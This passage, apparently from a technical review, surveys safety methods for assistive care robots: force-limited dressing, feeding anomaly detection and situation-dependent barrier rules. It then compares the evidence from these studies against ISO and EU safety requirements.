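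If the model's inputs don't distinguish people who can lean forward from people who can't, it mostly copies the movement that works for those who lean, which stops the spoon short of the lips. The food then usually stays out of reach for someone who can't lean. About one time in seven, the model would instead move the spoon all the way in, which could hit a person who is already leaning forward.

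Recording each person's group would separate the two movements, but it would leave only 100 successes for the second group, and many of Tytarenko's tasks needed 300. Each additional success would take about ten attempts with the people a failed attempt is most likely to affect.

RIGID could supply some of the missing variety in simulation, but one frontier takes roughly 30 million simulated steps. This variety is still needed when a constraint keeps the robot's actions close to the recordings, because the constraint doesn't limit what the person does.

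### Dressing with a limit on force

Dressing research has gone further with real contact. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Force-Constrained Visual Policy*, combined a reinforcement learning policy with a learned force limit. Simulators reproduce the look of clothing well enough to train a policy, but not the forces it puts on a body, so the researchers learned the two parts separately:

1. They trained a policy with SAC in simulation to pull a sleeve up an arm, using a three-dimensional point cloud of the arm and garment. The simulated people varied in size and arm position.
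2. They trained a second network on recordings of real people to predict the force after the next movement. Its inputs are the point cloud $o$, the five latest force readings $F$ and the proposed action $a$.
3. At each step, the robot samples many actions, some from the policy and some at random, and solves approximately

$$\max_a\ \pi(a \mid o) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(o, F, a) \le \tau .$$

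Here $\hat f$ is the predicted force and $\tau$ is the limit. The robot discards every action with a predicted force above the limit and carries out the remaining action with the highest probability under the policy. If no action passes, it takes the one with the lowest predicted force. FOCAL chooses among its decoded actions in almost the same way, but uses an estimate of hazard instead of force.

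The researchers first trained the policy in one simulator and treated a second one, with different physics, as the real world. The table compares the combined method with the policy alone and with a policy trained by the usual multiplier method for constrained problems.

| Method | Share of arm dressed | Average excess force | Episodes in the second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision policy alone | 0.77 | 45.45 | 0 |
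| Vision policy with force limit | 0.74 | 2.65 | 225 |
| Policy trained with a multiplier | 0.52 | 4.83 | 8,278 |

Excess force is measured in simulator units that do not correspond to newtons. The separate force model needed far fewer new episodes because it only had to learn to predict, while the multiplier method had to keep improving a policy by trial and error.

Ten volunteers aged 19 to 36 then took part in 240 trials with a real robot, 80 for each of three methods. The force limit was 5.4 newtons, and the robot stopped if the force passed 15 newtons. With the limit, the sleeve covered 81% of the arm on average, compared with 71% for the policy alone. The average excess force was 0.089 newtons, compared with 0.34 and 0.39 for the two methods without the limit. Dressing probably improved because high force often meant the garment had caught on the arm, so avoiding high force also kept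 the garment from getting stuck.

An average excess of 0.089 newtons can still include brief, hard pulls. A force of almost 15 newtons for 1% of a trial, or half a second of a 50-second trial, would produce about the same average excess. The sensor also cannot show whether the pull is spread along the sleeve or concentrated on a thumb, because it is in the robot's wrist.

At 4% of steps, no sampled action had a predicted force below the limit. The prediction error was small, but it was higher for the ten new volunteers (0.048 newtons) than for the people in the training data (0.006 newtons). The volunteers all held their arms still. Sun, Wang and colleagues expect the method to work for older people if the training data include them, but they have not tested this.

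The force model relied on 264 real dressing trials with 11 other people, and some trials included random movements. At 40 to 60 seconds each, the trials amounted to about three to four and a half hours of physical contact. The force limit therefore needed less interaction than retraining the policy, but it could not have come from the simulator's data alone.

### Dressing an arm that moves

Hao and colleagues removed the requirement that the person keep still. They trained a policy in simulation and distilled it by imitating only its better episodes. They then ran this policy on eight volunteers, who moved their arms in eight different ways, and recorded camera and force data from 192 trials. They used these data to adjust the policy offline with implicit Q-learning, which learns from recorded actions using the same kind of asymmetric loss as FISOR's hazard critic.

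The training reward combined dressing progress with a penalty for excessive force. A vision-language model judged which of two images showed the garment further on, and the researchers added labels based on time, assuming that later images usually show more progress. In 264 trials with 12 people, the robot dressed 85% of the arm on average.

Hao and colleagues object that minimising force, as the earlier system does, may sometimes conflict with completing the task. Their method lets the policy use force readings to decide how to move. It also penalises force, but enough progress on the task can outweigh the penalty.

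A diffusion policy has also dressed moving people. *Dressing in Motion* (2026) reports a success rate of 89% over 252 trials. Its safety threshold for the force on the tool was 120 newtons, eight times the level at which Sun, Wang and colleagues stopped their robot. A threshold that high may prevent serious accidents, but it does not ensure comfort, and the success rate measures only how well the robot dressed people.

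### Detecting unusual meals

A generative model can also watch a robot without choosing its actions. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, trained a variational autoencoder on 17 signals from normal feeding attempts. The signals included sound, forces on the spoon, joint torques and the positions of the spoon and mouth. The model has a memory of earlier readings, and at each moment it outputs a mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $\Sigma_t$ for the signals it expects. The anomaly score is

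$$-\log p(x_t;\, \mu_t, \Sigma_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the actual reading. Some stages of a normal meal are harder to reconstruct than others, so a second model estimates the usual score for the current stage. The detector raises an alarm when the actual score exceeds the usual one by a set amount. This avoids many of the false alarms that a single fixed threshold would cause.

The data came from 1,555 feeding attempts with 24 able-bodied people. In 160 of these attempts, a volunteer, an experimenter or the robot deliberately caused one of 12 types of anomaly, such as a collision with the face, a sound from the user or a frozen robot. The researchers tested the detector on people who were not in its final training data. Its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 0.871, compared with 0.808 for the next best method. It would therefore rank a random anomalous attempt as more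 anomalous than a random normal one about 87% of the time.

In the example of a spoon hitting a face, the detector first raised an alarm as the force began to rise, so it detected the collision but did not predict it. A quick stop could still limit the harm. The detector only raises an alarm, so the robot also needs a suitable fallback for each kind of anomaly.

The volunteers also acted out the anomalies after watching demonstration videos, and the researchers asked them to keep their upper bodies still to imitate limited mobility. Real spasms or coughing may look different. If the training data doesn't include a new user's ordinary tremor, the detector may flag every meal as anomalous.

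### Rules that depend on the situation

Some dangers depend on what the robot is holding and who is nearby. For example, a robot holding a knife can safely be closer to a person when the blade points away from them. Wu and colleagues built E²-CARE, a system that adjusts its rules to such situations. It combines the room, the robot, its tool and the people into a three-dimensional map of objects and their relations. Engineers define the hard rules in advance, such as a minimum distance from people. A language model uses the map and the user's stated preferences to add soft rules, such as not blocking the view of a television during a meal.

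The system turns each rule into a barrier function. If a skill commands the joint velocity $u_{\text{cmd}}$, a filter finds the velocity $u$ that minimises

$$\|u - u_{\text{cmd}}\|^2 + \sum_i s_i^2 .$$

The result must satisfy every hard barrier condition but may fall short of soft condition $i$ by an amount $s_i \ge 0$. The filter therefore changes the movement as little as possible and relaxes preferences rather than hard rules.

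Wu and colleagues tested the system in 130 simulated homes, 30 of them with equipment such as hospital beds and hoists. It satisfied all the rules at 96% of time steps during meals in front of the television. The text gives 82.8% as the lowest rate across scenarios, but the table lists 75.2% for bathing in a bathtub chair and 65.9% for bathing in bed, which was the hardest task and involved the most skin contact. Even with perfect perception, the rate for bed bathing was only 73.5%. Adapting the rules helped, since a fixed set of barriers reached only 43.7% on that task.

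The researchers then tested feeding and meal preparation with real robots and five volunteers aged 20 to 26 per scenario. In the feeding scenarios, volunteers rated the full system as safer and more appropriate than a version without the rules. The researchers did not run that version with a knife, because it would have been too dangerous.

Distance rules can't govern the moment when food enters the mouth, so the robot switches to a compliant controller, which gives way under force, and stops if the force exceeds a limit. The language model also writes its rules only once per skill. The filter reacts to a person's movement within milliseconds, but if the person starts to choke halfway through a bite, the model writes no new rule until the next skill begins.

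A vision-language-action model trained on 300 demonstrations produced the movements for cutting and peeling. Here, calculated constraints limited a generative policy, the reverse of using a generative model to constrain a reinforcement learning policy. Wu and colleagues left learned caregiving policies out of their comparisons because they consider such policies too immature, given the lack of data.

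### How close the evidence comes to daily care

The settings of these tests differ as much as their methods.

| Setting | System | Source of the movements | Main safety measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Tytarenko's four care tasks | Diffusion model that replaced a reinforcement learning policy | Copying only successes |
| Virtual reality, 8 able-bodied people | Revised Assistive Gym policies | Reinforcement learning | Force penalty in training |
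| Laboratory, 10 volunteers | Force-constrained dressing | Reinforcement learning | Learned force prediction |
| Laboratory, 12 volunteers | Dressing with arm motions | Reinforcement learning, adjusted offline | Force penalty in training |
| Laboratory, 5 volunteers per scenario | E²-CARE | Programmed skills and a vision-language-action model | Calculated barriers and force stop |
| 8 people with motor impairments, and one home | Feeding robot from 2019 | Programmed subtasks | Monitoring and a stop button |

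The feeding robot in the last row comes from *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019). It succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts with people who had motor impairments, and the one failure occurred when a participant accidentally pressed the stop button. Participants rated its comfort at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 2.88 for their existing way of eating. Another user, Henry Evans, fed himself with it at home in every trial. This is the strongest evidence of usefulness in the table, but the robot did not use a reinforcement learning policy.

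Of the systems in the table, only Tytarenko's uses a generative model of actions to make a reinforcement learning policy safer, and it was tested only in simulation. Among the systems tested with people, force-constrained dressing is the most similar. It limits a reinforcement learning policy with a model learned from recordings, but that model predicts a single force and does not generate behaviour. Hao and colleagues also tested their filtered policy with volunteers, after further training on real contact data.

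In Yoneda and colleagues' study, volunteers steered a spacecraft or a robot arm that did not touch them. A robot using PACS fed a real person, but only in a demonstration, and TAIL-Safe's robot handled objects. None of these tests shows how a generative constraint on a reinforcement learning policy would work for a person with a disability or in a home.

### What safety rules ask for

A manufacturer needs evidence about each hazard, which a success rate does not provide. ISO 13482, the international standard for personal care robots published in 2014, requires a manufacturer to identify each hazard, estimate its risk, reduce it and verify that the protective measure works. For a feeding robot, a hazard analysis would treat a spoon against the teeth, hot food and a trapped hand separately. A success rate of 86% does not distinguish between these hazards and may not count them at all. If the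 manufacturer sells the robot as a medical device, medical-device law applies instead.

Numerical limits on contact come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It lists maximum forces and pressures for different parts of the body, such as 65 newtons on the muscles of the face and 150 on the upper arm for sustained or clamping contact. The 2025 edition of the industrial robot standard ISO 10218-2 incorporated this material. The limits are based on when healthy adults begin to feel pain, so they may be too high for someone with fragile skin and of little use for someone who can't feel or report pain. To check them, a manufacturer has to measure peak force and pressure at the point of contact, rather than average excess force at the robot's wrist.

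The European Union's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. It requires an independent body to assess systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. A generative model that blocks dangerous movements performs a safety function, but it is debatable whether a network that no longer changes after training counts as self-evolving.

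Engineers also rate safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. A common target for robots, performance level d in the standard ISO 13849, is less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Engineers calculate the rate from the circuit design and the known failure rates of its components, but a neural network has no such known rates. Showing by testing alone, with 95% confidence, that a network meets the target would take three million hours without a dangerous failure, or about 340 years of continuous use, whereas the 80 trials of force-constrained dressing lasted a little over an hour in total.
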